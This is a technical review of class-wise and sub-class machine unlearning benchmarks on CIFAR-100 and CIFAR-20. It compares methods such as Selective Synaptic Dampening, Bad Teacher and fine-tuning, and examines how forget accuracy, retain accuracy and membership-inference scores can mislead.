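# Class-wise and sub-class unlearning tests on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, and what they show about forgetting in general

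## The two label sets and how forgetting is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. The demand comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete data about them, and a model trained on that data may have memorised some of it. Developers also want to remove mislabelled, outdated or harmful material. They could delete the data and train a new model from scratch, but doing this for every request takes too much computation when the model is large, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model with less computation.

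Fan, Liu and colleagues noted in *SalUn* (2023) that researchers have studied unlearning mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then remove one class, such as rockets. In a variant, they use the same photographs under 20 broader labels, called CIFAR-20, and remove only the rockets from the class "vehicles 2". Whether success in such a test amounts to forgetting in general depends on how success is measured, and papers that use the same terms often measure different things.

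### The retrained reference

Call the full training set $D$. The examples to remove form the forget set, $D_f$, and all the others form the retain set, $D_r$. A model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone is the retrained reference, the standard that an unlearned model should match. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, put this formally. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $\mathcal{P}$ the probability distribution of the weights that a procedure produces. Unlearning is exact if a measure of distance $\mathcal{K}$ between two such distributions is zero:

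$$\mathcal{K}\big(\mathcal{P}(U(A(D), D, D_f)),\ \mathcal{P}(A(D_r))\big) = 0$$

The definition compares distributions because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the images vary from run to run, so even two retrained references end up with different weights. Approximate unlearning relaxes the condition to

$$\mathcal{P}(U(A(D), D, D_f)) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathcal{P}(A(D_r)) + \delta$$

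For any collection of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them must be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance $\delta$. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the condition is exact again.

Estimating these distributions for a deep network would take a very large number of training runs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, estimated them for a toy problem by training 100 times, but used readout functions for deep networks. A readout is anything an observer can compute from the weights, such as accuracy on some images, the confidence of the outputs, or the time the model takes to relearn the removed data. They proved that the difference between two models on any readout is never larger than the difference between their weight distributions, so models with matching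 weight distributions also match on every readout. But a model can match the reference on one readout, such as accuracy on the forget set, and differ on the rest, which limits every class-removal test.

Golatkar and colleagues also limit what forgetting has to remove. It must remove only the additional information, which is the part that an observer could not have worked out from the retain set. For example, anyone can guess, without looking at the model, that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes.

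### One set of pictures under two sets of labels

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, according to the dataset's web page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each image has a "fine" label for its class and a "coarse" label for its superclass, and each of the 20 superclasses contains five classes. For example, "people" contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman; "fish" contains aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout; and "large natural outdoor scenes" contains cloud, forest, mountain, plain and sea.

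CIFAR-20 has the same images as CIFAR-100 but uses only the coarse labels for training. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues merged the classes this way in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023) and called the result CIFARSuper20. Each of the 20 classes has 2,500 training images. The 500 rocket images make up a fifth of "vehicles 2", which also includes lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and they are 1% of the 50,000 training images in both versions.

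The hierarchy lets a researcher keep the forget set fixed and change only how it relates to the labels. Removing the rockets leaves the 100-class model with no examples of the label "rocket". The 20-class model still has examples of "vehicles 2", which covers rockets and four other classes, so it might still label a picture of a rocket correctly based on what it learned from those four.

That difference alone changes how a method behaves. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, removed the same rocket images from a 100-class and a 20-class version of ResNet18, a small standard image network. Their method shrinks weights that are specific to the forget set, and a threshold sets how specific a weight must be. Thresholds from about 10 to 80 worked for the 100-class model, but only 5 to 25 worked for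 the 20-class model. Thresholds below these ranges reduced accuracy on the retain set, and thresholds above them began to leave traces of the rockets.

The hierarchy is loose. Krizhevsky concedes on the same page that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and that bears are not really carnivores. More important for unlearning, the five classes in a superclass can be near-duplicates at 32 by 32 pixels, like girl and boy, or have little in common, like rocket and lawn-mower. A result for one sub-class is therefore a weak guide to results for others.

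### Three kinds of request

In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) used the three kinds of unlearning request that have become standard. Class-wise unlearning removes every example of a label that the model outputs. Sub-class unlearning removes one fine class from a model that outputs only superclasses. Random unlearning removes examples drawn from anywhere in the training set, which in this paper were 100 images from CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes. They also removed a complete superclass from a CIFAR-20 model, which is a class-wise request, so the dataset's name in a results table doesn't identify the kind of test.

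Chundawat and colleagues traced the class-wise request to *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021), which removed one or several classes at once from models with up to 100 classes. They traced the removal of part of a class to Golatkar and colleagues, and random removal to a later paper from the same group. But the 2019 paper by Golatkar and colleagues already included experiments on removing a whole class, and its partial request was for a hundred images that no fine label distinguished from the rest of their class.

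The term "sub-class" still covers both meanings. Xie, He and colleagues (2024), in *Siamese Machine Unlearning with Knowledge Vaporization and Concentration*, use it for removing 90% of the training images of one ordinary class (automobile in CIFAR-10, dolphin in CIFAR-100). The model still learns the class from the remaining 10%. Their retrained reference correctly labelled 79.8% of the removed automobile images and 27.9% of the removed dolphin images, with only 50 dolphin images left for training. In the CIFAR-20 test, no rocket images remain, so the reference can label rockets correctly only because of what it learned from sibling classes. The two tests measure different things, so their results should not be compared.

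### Methods that recur

Eight methods come up again and again in these experiments.

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the model loses the rest along the way.
- Gradient ascent, or "negative gradient", runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model's error there grows.
- Random labelling trains the model on the forget images with random labels; Amnesiac is a version that mixes in the retain set with its true labels.
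- Bad Teacher trains the model to copy an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set.
- UNSIR, from Tarun and colleagues, never touches the forget images: it generates noise that maximises the model's error for the class, trains on that noise together with some retained images, and then repairs the damage with a further pass over retained images.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole.
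- SalUn applies random labelling, with continued training on the retain set, but changes only the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive, by default half of them.
- SCRUB pulls the model towards the original model's outputs on the retain set and pushes it away from them on the forget set.

### Accuracy and attack scores

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set images that the model labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set. Each can be measured on the training images in the set or on held-out test images of the same classes. The held-out measurement is noisy for a single CIFAR-100 class because it uses only 100 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

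Unlearning tests need to report retain accuracy alongside forget accuracy, because a method can easily cause forgetting by ruining the whole model. In a class-wise test on CIFAR-10 by Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent made the model mislabel 99.9% of the forget set, but retain accuracy fell to 38.9%.

The third common measure is the membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. It works because models are usually more accurate and more confident on images they were trained on. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes a typical version. The evaluators train a simple predictor on equal numbers of retained training images and test images to tell the two groups apart by the model's confidence, then run it on the forget set. The score is the fraction of the forget set that the predictor classifies as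 non-members.

A high score is good on that scale, but a low score is good in papers that instead count the forget images the predictor classifies as members. Papers also define accuracy scores differently. Suppose the retrained reference labels 80% of the forget set correctly and an unlearned model labels 85% correctly. The unlearned model's forget accuracy is 85, its "unlearning accuracy" as Fan and colleagues define it is 15, and its "forgetting accuracy" as Li and colleagues define it is 5, the gap between the two models.

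| Paper | Name of the score | What it counts | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chundawat and colleagues | Accuracy on forget set | Forget images labelled correctly | Close to the reference |
| Fan and colleagues | Unlearning accuracy | Forget images labelled wrongly | Close to the reference |
| Li and colleagues | Forgetting accuracy | Difference from the reference | Low |
| *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* | MIA-Efficacy | Forget images judged non-members | High |
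| Li and colleagues | MIA-Efficacy | Forget images judged non-members | High |
| Chundawat and colleagues | Membership attack probability | Forget images judged members | Low |
| Xie and colleagues | MIA | Forget images judged members | Low |

Even once the direction of an attack score is settled, the score means little without the reference model's score for comparison. When Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the predictor classified only 12.9% of the removed images as non-members, although the retrained reference model had never trained on any of them. The reference model labelled about 95% of those images correctly, much the same as its accuracy on test images, and this kind of attack easily misclassifies images as training data when the model labels them confidently and correctly. When a whole class was removed instead, the same attack on the reference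 model classified all the removed images as non-members.

The measures can also contradict each other on a single model. In the class-wise test by Fan and colleagues, the fine-tuned model still labelled 68% of the removed class correctly, yet the attack judged 93.5% of those images to be non-members. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) reports that four of the five attack scores it set out to use could be moved to any value between 0 and 1 by small changes in the ratio of training to test images given to the predictor, even though the ratio stayed near one. The fifth score jumped to one extreme or the other. The paper concludes that the attack could not reliably show whether even a retrained model had forgotten. This finding concerns only one implementation, but it is of a common type, so small differences in attack score between two methods deserve little trust.

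### Two goals, and a stronger claim

Some experiments aim to match the retrained reference, while others aim to drive forget accuracy as low as possible. In class-wise unlearning the two goals coincide, because a model trained without any example of a label practically never outputs it, so the reference's forget accuracy is zero. The goals differ when the remaining training data still includes the correct label. When Golatkar and colleagues removed a hundred images of one CIFAR-10 class, the reference got only 19.3% of them wrong, so a method that got all hundred wrong would have missed the target by about 80 points.

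Chundawat and colleagues explain why overshooting is a fault. If a model forgets Boeing aircraft but still knows other aeroplanes, it should keep calling most Boeings aeroplanes. A model that reliably calls them mushrooms must still recognise Boeings in some way, and an outsider can notice the pattern. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, where an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Yet the results table in Chundawat and colleagues' paper marks forget accuracy with a downward arrow, as though lower were always better. Xie and colleagues explicitly use "lower is better" for whole classes and "closer to the reference is better" for parts of a class.

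The right goal depends on the purpose. A person who withdraws a photograph is owed a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that photograph, so the reference is the natural standard. A developer who wants an image generator to stop producing nudity cares about the output, so Fan and colleagues counted how many such images remained. The reference can even be a bad target for correcting wrong labels. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) found that moving a model towards the reference was counterproductive when the mislabelled images belonged to none of the classes.

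General forgetting is a stronger claim than either goal. It means that the model has lost a body of knowledge, and that the loss extends beyond the tested images and labels to new examples and other ways of asking, and persists after later training. Low forget accuracy does not establish this. Golatkar and colleagues included a baseline that only deleted the removed class from the model's last layer. Forget accuracy fell to zero, but the earlier layers kept everything they had learned about the class.

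Matching the reference does not establish general forgetting either. The reference that still recognised four in five of the hundred removed images had forgotten them perfectly by the formal definition, yet it could plainly still recognise the class. Models that match on accuracy can also differ in other ways. In the CIFAR-10 class-wise test by Golatkar and colleagues, gradient ascent nearly matched the reference. Both had 100% error on the removed class and no error on the retain set, and test error was 20.2% for gradient ascent and 21.1% for the reference. But when the researchers trained the gradient-ascent model on the removed class again, it recovered within a few passes over the data, much faster than a model that had never learned the class. Relearning tests only the effect of later training. Testing forgetting on new examples requires held-out pictures, and testing it under other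 ways of asking requires a method of querying the model that does not rely on the removed label.

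## Removing "rocket" from a 100-class model

In 2023 Foster and colleagues tested their method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, by removing the rocket class from classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Before unlearning, their ResNet18 labelled 80.9% of rockets correctly. Afterwards it labelled none correctly, the same result as a model retrained without rockets. Later papers reused the same classes and scores, so they share any weakness in the test.

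### How Selective Synaptic Dampening works

The method starts from a guess that some weights matter a great deal for a few training images and hardly at all for the rest. Foster and colleagues treat these weights as storing memorised detail, and weights that matter for most images as storing general knowledge. They think general knowledge doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, because a network that detects the shape of a person is harmless, unlike one that recognises Jane Smith.

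To measure how much weight $i$ matters to a set of images $S$, they use the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$I_i(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the full list of weights. The importance of weight $i$ is based on how fast the log-probability of the correct label changes as that weight moves. This rate is squared for each image, and the importance is the average of the squares over the set.

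The crudest way to use these numbers would be to set every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero. Almost every weight has some, so this would wreck the model. Selective Synaptic Dampening instead compares a weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the whole training set, and changes the weight only if the first is more than $\alpha$ times the second:

$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases} \beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } I_i(D_f) > \alpha\, I_i(D) \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, I_i(D)}{I_i(D_f)},\ 1\right)$$

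Here $\alpha$ is the selection threshold, and $\lambda$ sets how gently the method shrinks a selected weight. The retain set would be the more natural choice for the comparison, but using the full training set $D$ lets a developer compute its importances once, store them and delete the training data. When the forget set is small, the two choices give nearly the same values.

The values used for ResNet18 are $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 0.05 on the rocket images and 0.002 overall. The ratio is 25, which is above 10, so the method selects the weight. The dampening factor is $0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04$, and the weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.02. If the importance on rockets were 0.015, the ratio would be 7.5 and the weight would stay at 0.5.

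Foster and colleagues added the dampening factor so that a weight just over the threshold would be dampened less than one far above it, but at these settings even a weight just over the threshold loses most of its size. Every selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so $\beta_i$ is always below $\lambda/\alpha$, which here is 0.1. A weight with a ratio of 10.1 therefore loses 90% of its size, while one with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged.

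Removing rockets this way changed 1.7% of the weights in the 100-class ResNet18. The run took 120 seconds, compared with 1,805 for retraining. Loading the model and computing the scores took about 111 of those 120 seconds. The method does no further training to repair damage, so harm to the other classes builds up over repeated requests. Foster and colleagues accept that it can handle only a limited number of requests.

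### The rocket results

The paper tested ResNet18, which has 11 million weights, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), a different kind of image network with 85 million. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) reused the benchmark for a later method in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* and specified that retain accuracy means accuracy on test images of the retained classes. The attack score here is the share of removed images judged to be members, and the goal is to match the reference's score. All figures are percentages.

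| Model | ResNet18 retain | ResNet18 forget | ResNet18 attack | ViT retain | ViT forget | ViT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 80.9 | 93.4 | 88.9 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Retrained reference | 72.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 74.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.1 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 80.8 | 0.5 | 19.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
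| Amnesiac | 73.3 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| UNSIR | 73.9 | 28.7 | 1.9 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 29.1 |

Most of the methods tie with the retrained model on forget accuracy, so Foster and colleagues rely mainly on the attack score. They define good unlearning as matching the retrained model's attack score. Their dampening method did well by that standard on ResNet18, where the attack identified 11 of the 500 rocket training images after dampening and about five after retraining. Amnesiac did badly on ResNet18 and well on ViT.

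On ResNet18, the retrained model is 3.4 points less accurate than the original on the other 99 classes. Removing one class should, if anything, make the rest slightly easier to tell apart, so the two training runs probably differed in more than the rocket images. On ViT, the retrained model is 1.2 points more accurate than the original. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a method can score better on ResNet18 by losing accuracy on the remaining classes. Amnesiac, at 73.3%, is closer to the retrained model than Selective Synaptic Dampening, at 74.5%, but it classifies the remaining images less accurately.

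### Removing all of "vehicles 2"

The same paper removed the whole superclass "vehicles 2", all five classes, from a CIFAR-20 model. This is a class-wise request, like removing "rocket" from the 100-class model. Removing only rockets from the 20-class model, which the paper also did, is not class-wise, and the reference model still labels some rockets correctly afterward.

Forget accuracy again fell to zero on both networks for the reference, Selective Synaptic Dampening and Amnesiac. Fine-tuning reduced it to zero on ResNet18 and 0.04% on ViT. It was still 3.6% on ResNet18 and 4.9% on ViT after Bad Teacher, and 46.9% and 70.3% after UNSIR. With Selective Synaptic Dampening, retain accuracy on ResNet18 was 83.0%, compared with 82.7% for the original model. On ViT, it fell from 95.7% to 93.1%, below the reference's 94.9%.

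The attack scores are harder to interpret here. The attack classified 13.5% of the removed images as training data for the retrained ResNet18 and 23.0% for the retrained ViT, although neither model had trained on them. After Selective Synaptic Dampening, the rates were 6.7% for ResNet18 and 7.0% for ViT, so the method overshot the retrained reference on both networks.

The reference model's score also depends heavily on which class is removed. Among the five CIFAR-100 classes that Foster and colleagues removed from ViT, it ranged from 0.7% for mushroom to 21.5% for baby. Finding the right target for a given class therefore requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

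### Why the retrained model scores zero

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the model picks the class with the largest. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$. The probability the model assigns to that class is $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and training minimises the loss $L = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. For the rocket logit $z_u$, the slope of the loss is

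$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u} = p_u - \mathbf{1}[y = u]$$

The last term is 1 for a picture of a rocket and 0 for any other picture. With no rockets in the training data, it is always 0, so the slope is $p_u$, which is always positive. Every training image therefore pushes the rocket logit down. By the end of training, the logit is so low that the model almost never predicts "rocket", even for pictures of rockets.

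Accuracy on rockets is zero because the training data contains no "rocket" labels. It would be zero whether the network's inner layers separated rockets perfectly from everything else or the network could not tell a rocket from a lamp.

A developer can also get a forget accuracy of 0 without unlearning anything, by fixing the original model's rocket logit at a huge negative number and changing nothing else. Golatkar and colleagues did much the same in their last-layer baseline. Retain accuracy can't fall, because the change only removes a wrong answer for retained images, so any that the model labelled correctly before stay correct. In the ResNet18 test above, this trick would have given a forget accuracy of 0 and a retain accuracy of at least 76.3%, higher than that of any unlearning method in the table.

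*UnAct* (2026) ran this baseline on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, blocking the class by setting its bias to −10,000. This requires only the class number and no images. The paper's output-based score is near zero when a model has stopped predicting the removed class and kept its retain accuracy. The blocked models scored 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33 on the three datasets, which matched real unlearning methods.

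The paper also compares the labels that the blocked and retrained models gave to test images of the removed class. The labels matched for 62.4% of the images on CIFAR-10, 46.0% on CIFAR-20 and 45.0% on CIFAR-100. So although the two models have the same forget accuracy, they give different labels to more than half of the rocket images. Two separately retrained models would also differ on some images, particularly with 99 labels to choose from, and we can't call 45% low without knowing how often that happens.

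Some unlearning methods train the model to imitate the original with one output blocked. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) takes the original model's probabilities for an image, sets the removed class to zero, scales up the others until they add to one, and trains the model to reproduce the result. If the model learned this target perfectly, it would give forget images the same labels as the original model with that output blocked. Training can also change the inner layers, but forget accuracy doesn't measure this. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, SCRUB and Amnesiac all did well on forget accuracy, retain accuracy and attack score in class-wise tests, but the models they produced still had internal features that differed substantially from those of retrained models.

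### Fine-tuning nearly matches retraining

The slope of the loss also explains why continued training on the retain set alone lowers forget accuracy. In the rocket test, five passes of this fine-tuning over the retained images reduced forget accuracy to zero on ResNet18. Fine-tuning looked poor there because retain accuracy fell by 12 points.

In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) tested a longer fine-tuning run. They removed the truck class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning for 50 passes with a tuned, decaying learning rate. The fine-tuned model misclassified every removed image, and the attack classified every one as a non-member, both matching the reference. Test accuracy was 94.99%, against 95.14% for retraining. Averaged over four scores, the gap to the reference was 0.04 points, and fine-tuning used about a fifth of the computation. The other methods in the comparison,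 including SalUn, came within 0.02 points.

This was a different dataset with a tenth as many classes, so the result doesn't prove that a longer run would have made fine-tuning succeed in the rocket test. It does suggest that much of the 12-point loss came from the short schedule. Khalil and colleagues concluded that class-wise removal is relatively easy and devoted most of their paper to random removal. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100 instead, fine-tuning's average gap rose to 3.4 points on ResNet18 and 14.8 on ViT.

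They also recorded which classes the models assigned to the removed truck images, which reveals differences between methods with similar forget accuracy. NegGrad+ in the table below combines fine-tuning with gradient ascent on the forget set.

| Model | Truck | Automobile | Airplane | Ship | Average gap over the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 69.3% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 0.00 |
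| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 0.04 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 43.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 0.02 |

On the usual scores, NegGrad+ is slightly closer than fine-tuning to the retrained reference model, but it is much further away in how it labels trucks. The retrained model labels about seven in ten trucks as automobiles, while NegGrad+ does so for fewer than half. Raising the error on truck images seems to have pushed many of them away from the class they most resemble. These are overall proportions, so unlike the *UnAct* comparison, they don't show whether fine-tuning and retraining agree on individual images. They are easy to report, but few class-wise tests include them.

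*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that a forget accuracy of zero proves little. The researchers removed one person from a network trained on the faces of ten people. Eight of the 13 unlearning methods they compared, including fine-tuning, reached a forget accuracy of exactly zero. Their own method has a main step that scatters the features of the removed class and a second step that trains on the retained images while raising the error on the removed ones. Without the main step, forget accuracy on test images was still zero, and only retain accuracy changed, falling from 89.1% to 87.9%. Forget accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the step meant to do the forgetting had any effect.

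### Tuning on the tested class

Selective Synaptic Dampening depends on good values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Foster and colleagues looked for them with 50 runs of an automatic search, trying $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100 and $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5. They tuned only on rocket and "vehicles 2", which are also the lead examples in the results. In the main text, they also report one class per dataset that they did not tune on, mushroom for CIFAR-100 and vegetables for CIFAR-20, and the method did about as well on these.

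The appendix covers the remaining classes, and unlearning went wrong for some of them. The table below combines the appendix's CIFAR-100 results with those that Foster, Fogarty and colleagues obtained for the same method on VGG11, an older image network. For ResNet18 and VGG11, it shows retain accuracy, since forget accuracy was always zero. For ViT, retain accuracy held up, so the table shows forget accuracy instead.

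| Class removed | ResNet18 retain | VGG11 retain | ViT forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 74.5 | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| Mushroom | 75.6 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| Lamp | 76.1 | 65.4 | 36.9 |
| Sea | 73.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| Baby | 44.1 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| Original model | 76.2 to 76.4 | 66.6 to 66.9 | 90.2 to 97.2 |

Removing "baby" from ResNet18 lowered accuracy on the other 99 classes by 32 points, and removing "sea" from VGG11 lowered it by 34. Removing "lamp" from ViT left more than a third of lamps correctly labelled. Among the CIFAR-20 superclasses, the bad case was "electrical devices", where ViT still labelled 53.5% of the images correctly. For the two networks in the 2023 paper, the search did not cover 16 class-wise cases on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20. Three of these clearly failed in this way, compared with none of the four cases the search covered.

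The attack score did not reveal either failure on ViT. It was 0.4% for lamp and 1.3% for electrical devices, lower than the reference's 2.3% and 9.8%. The model that still recognised a third of lamps was close to ideal by the paper's definition of good unlearning.

Foster, Fogarty and colleagues make a decent argument for tuning on one class and keeping the values. Nobody knows in advance which class a future request will name, so fixed values are closer to real use than a fresh search for each class. The same argument favors leading with results for classes the search never saw, because they are what a future request would look like.

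The failures were repairable. Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 for "baby" brought retain accuracy back to 73.0% with forget accuracy still at zero. A developer could have noticed the problem without a retrained model, since a 32-point drop in accuracy is obvious on any set of labelled test images. Schoepf and colleagues later designed an adaptive version of the method to avoid such manual tuning. The figures show that the method's result on rocket is a poor guide to its result on another class with the same settings, not that the method is unable to remove these classes.

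### How much 100 pictures can show

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy near 80% on the 100 test rockets, this gives the four points already mentioned, so the original model's true accuracy on new rocket pictures could easily be anywhere from 73% to 89%. The superclass has 500 test images, so its standard error at 80% is 1.8 points. The other 99 classes have 9,900 test images in total, so the standard error of retain accuracy is only about 0.4 points.

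If a model mislabels all 100 test rockets, its true accuracy on new ones could still be as high as 3% by the usual 95% confidence limit. This uncertainty hardly matters for the retrained and blocked models, because there is a separate reason to expect zero, but a method such as dampening has no such guarantee.

The plus-or-minus figures in these papers don't cover this source of error, because they describe only how much the score varied when the researchers repeated the unlearning and tested on the same pictures each time. The original ResNet18 has a forget accuracy of 80.9% "±0.00" because neither the model nor the pictures changed. Using the same pictures for every method makes comparisons between methods fairer, since an unusually hard set of rockets is hard for all of them.

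Most of the differences that matter in the rocket table are too large to be explained by sampling error. UNSIR's 28.7% on ResNet18, for example, is far from zero. But Bad Teacher's 4.2% on ViT varied by 5.2 points from run to run, so it would be rash to rank it below fine-tuning's 0.5%. The choice of class is a bigger concern than the choice of images. Dampening lost two points of retain accuracy on one class and 32 on another, a spread much larger than any of these standard errors, and the benchmark covers only five of the 100 classes.

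### Failures that the test still catches

The test is still useful because forget accuracy directly shows when a model can label rockets correctly, which plainly means the method has not removed them. After UNSIR, ViT labelled 65.3% of rockets and 83.9% of mushrooms correctly. Just in Time, which Foster, Fogarty and colleagues introduced in 2024, smooths the model's output around each forget image and uses no other data. With this method, ViT still labelled 51.9% of rockets correctly, but the attack score of 4.3% was close to the reference's 3.2%, so the attack alone would not have revealed the failure.

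Retain accuracy detects the opposite fault, which is damage to what the model should keep. Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise for weights that matter more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. In the 100-class rocket test by Foster and colleagues, its forget accuracy and attack score were both zero. But it labelled only 1.2% of the retained test images correctly, barely better than picking one of the 99 remaining labels at random. It also took about eight hours, while retraining took half an hour.

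A failed run in this test may not mean that the method fails in general. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) reports that UNSIR reached zero forget accuracy in its experiments, which included CIFAR-100. UNSIR also reached zero in the 2026 face test by Li and colleagues, though it reduced accuracy on the retained training images from 100% to 84%. Bad Teacher left at most 4.2% of rockets correctly labelled in the 2023 test, but 82.7% of the removed person's training photographs in the face test. The networks, images and settings all differed, so we can't tell from these results which factor was responsible. A score of 65% or 0% therefore applies to one method with one set of settings on one network, and a different laboratory may well get the reverse.

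## Removing "rocket", "sea" and "baby" from a 20-class model

Unlike the 100-class model, a 20-class model trained without rockets still learns the right label for them, "vehicles 2", from the four sibling classes. Training on the siblings raises the logit for "vehicles 2" and training on all other images lowers it, so the label a rocket gets depends on what it has in common with the siblings. Blocking the output also no longer works, because it would make the model mislabel all the siblings, which are 4% of the retain set.

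Chundawat and colleagues set up this test in 2023 to try out their method, Bad Teacher. They removed five sub-classes, one at a time: rocket from the superclass "vehicles 2", mushroom from fruit and vegetables, lamp from household electrical devices, baby from people, and sea from natural scenes. They expected this to be harder than ordinary class removal, because a method has to make the model forget one group of images without harming its performance on similar-looking ones.

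### How Bad Teacher works

Bad Teacher trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a competent teacher on retained images and those of an incompetent teacher on forget images. The student starts as a copy of the original model. The competent teacher is the original model, which stays fixed, and the incompetent teacher is an untrained network with random weights.

The method measures how far the student's probabilities $s_i$ are from a teacher's probabilities $t_i$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match:

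$$\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) = \sum_i t_i \ln \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

Write $T_s$ for the competent teacher and $T_d$ for the incompetent one, and let $l$ be 1 for a forget image and 0 for a retained image. The loss for image $x$ is

$$L(x) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

In the 20-class test, the student made one pass over all the forget images and 30% of the retain set. The method was about 70 times as fast as retraining.

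An untrained network gives each of the 20 labels a probability of roughly 5%. By copying it, the student loses confidence in the old answer without learning any particular wrong one. Chundawat and colleagues wanted this randomness as a protection, because if a model were always wrong about the removed images, someone could tell that they had been removed. They also expected the student to keep whatever it could have learned from other images of the same class.

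However, the loss does not make the student stop at that point. If the student copied the random teacher perfectly on babies, it would give "people" a probability of about 5%, whereas a model retrained without babies still classifies most of them as people. Bad Teacher can come close to the reference on babies only because training ends early, when the outputs are somewhere between those of the two teachers. For example, a student might give "people" 30% and each of the other 19 labels 3.7%. It would still label the baby correctly, but with much less confidence than before. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism, in which the predicted label often stays the same while the confidence falls.

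The choice of random teacher also matters more than Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge. With a ResNet34 student, they tried three sources of random outputs: an untrained ResNet34, an untrained ResNet18 and a random number generator. Accuracy on rockets was 1%, 15% and 5% respectively, against 4% for the reference, and on mushrooms it was 5%, 1% and 11%, against 2%. They called the change in performance negligible, but a score of 15% on 100 pictures has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 1% and 15%.

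They also tried a teacher trained for one pass over half of the retain set. Because that training included some images of boys and girls, its outputs for babies might be more sensible than a random network's. The paper reports this version only for rocket and mushroom, where the reference model gets almost everything wrong, so a random teacher does little harm.

### What retrained models do with each sub-class

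The table shows the percentage of images in each sub-class that models label correctly. The first three columns of figures come from Chundawat and colleagues, and the last two from the later rerun by Foster, Fogarty and colleagues.

| Sub-class | ResNet18, original | ResNet18, retrained | ViT, retrained | ViT, retrained (rerun) | VGG11, retrained (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82 | 3 | 9 | 22.3 | 11.5 |
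| Mushroom | 78 | 4 | 4 | 26.6 | 8.8 |
| Lamp | 77 | 14 | 13 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Baby | 93 | 82 | 92 | 93.2 | 67.7 |
| Sea | 97 | 83 | 85 | 95.1 | 85.5 |

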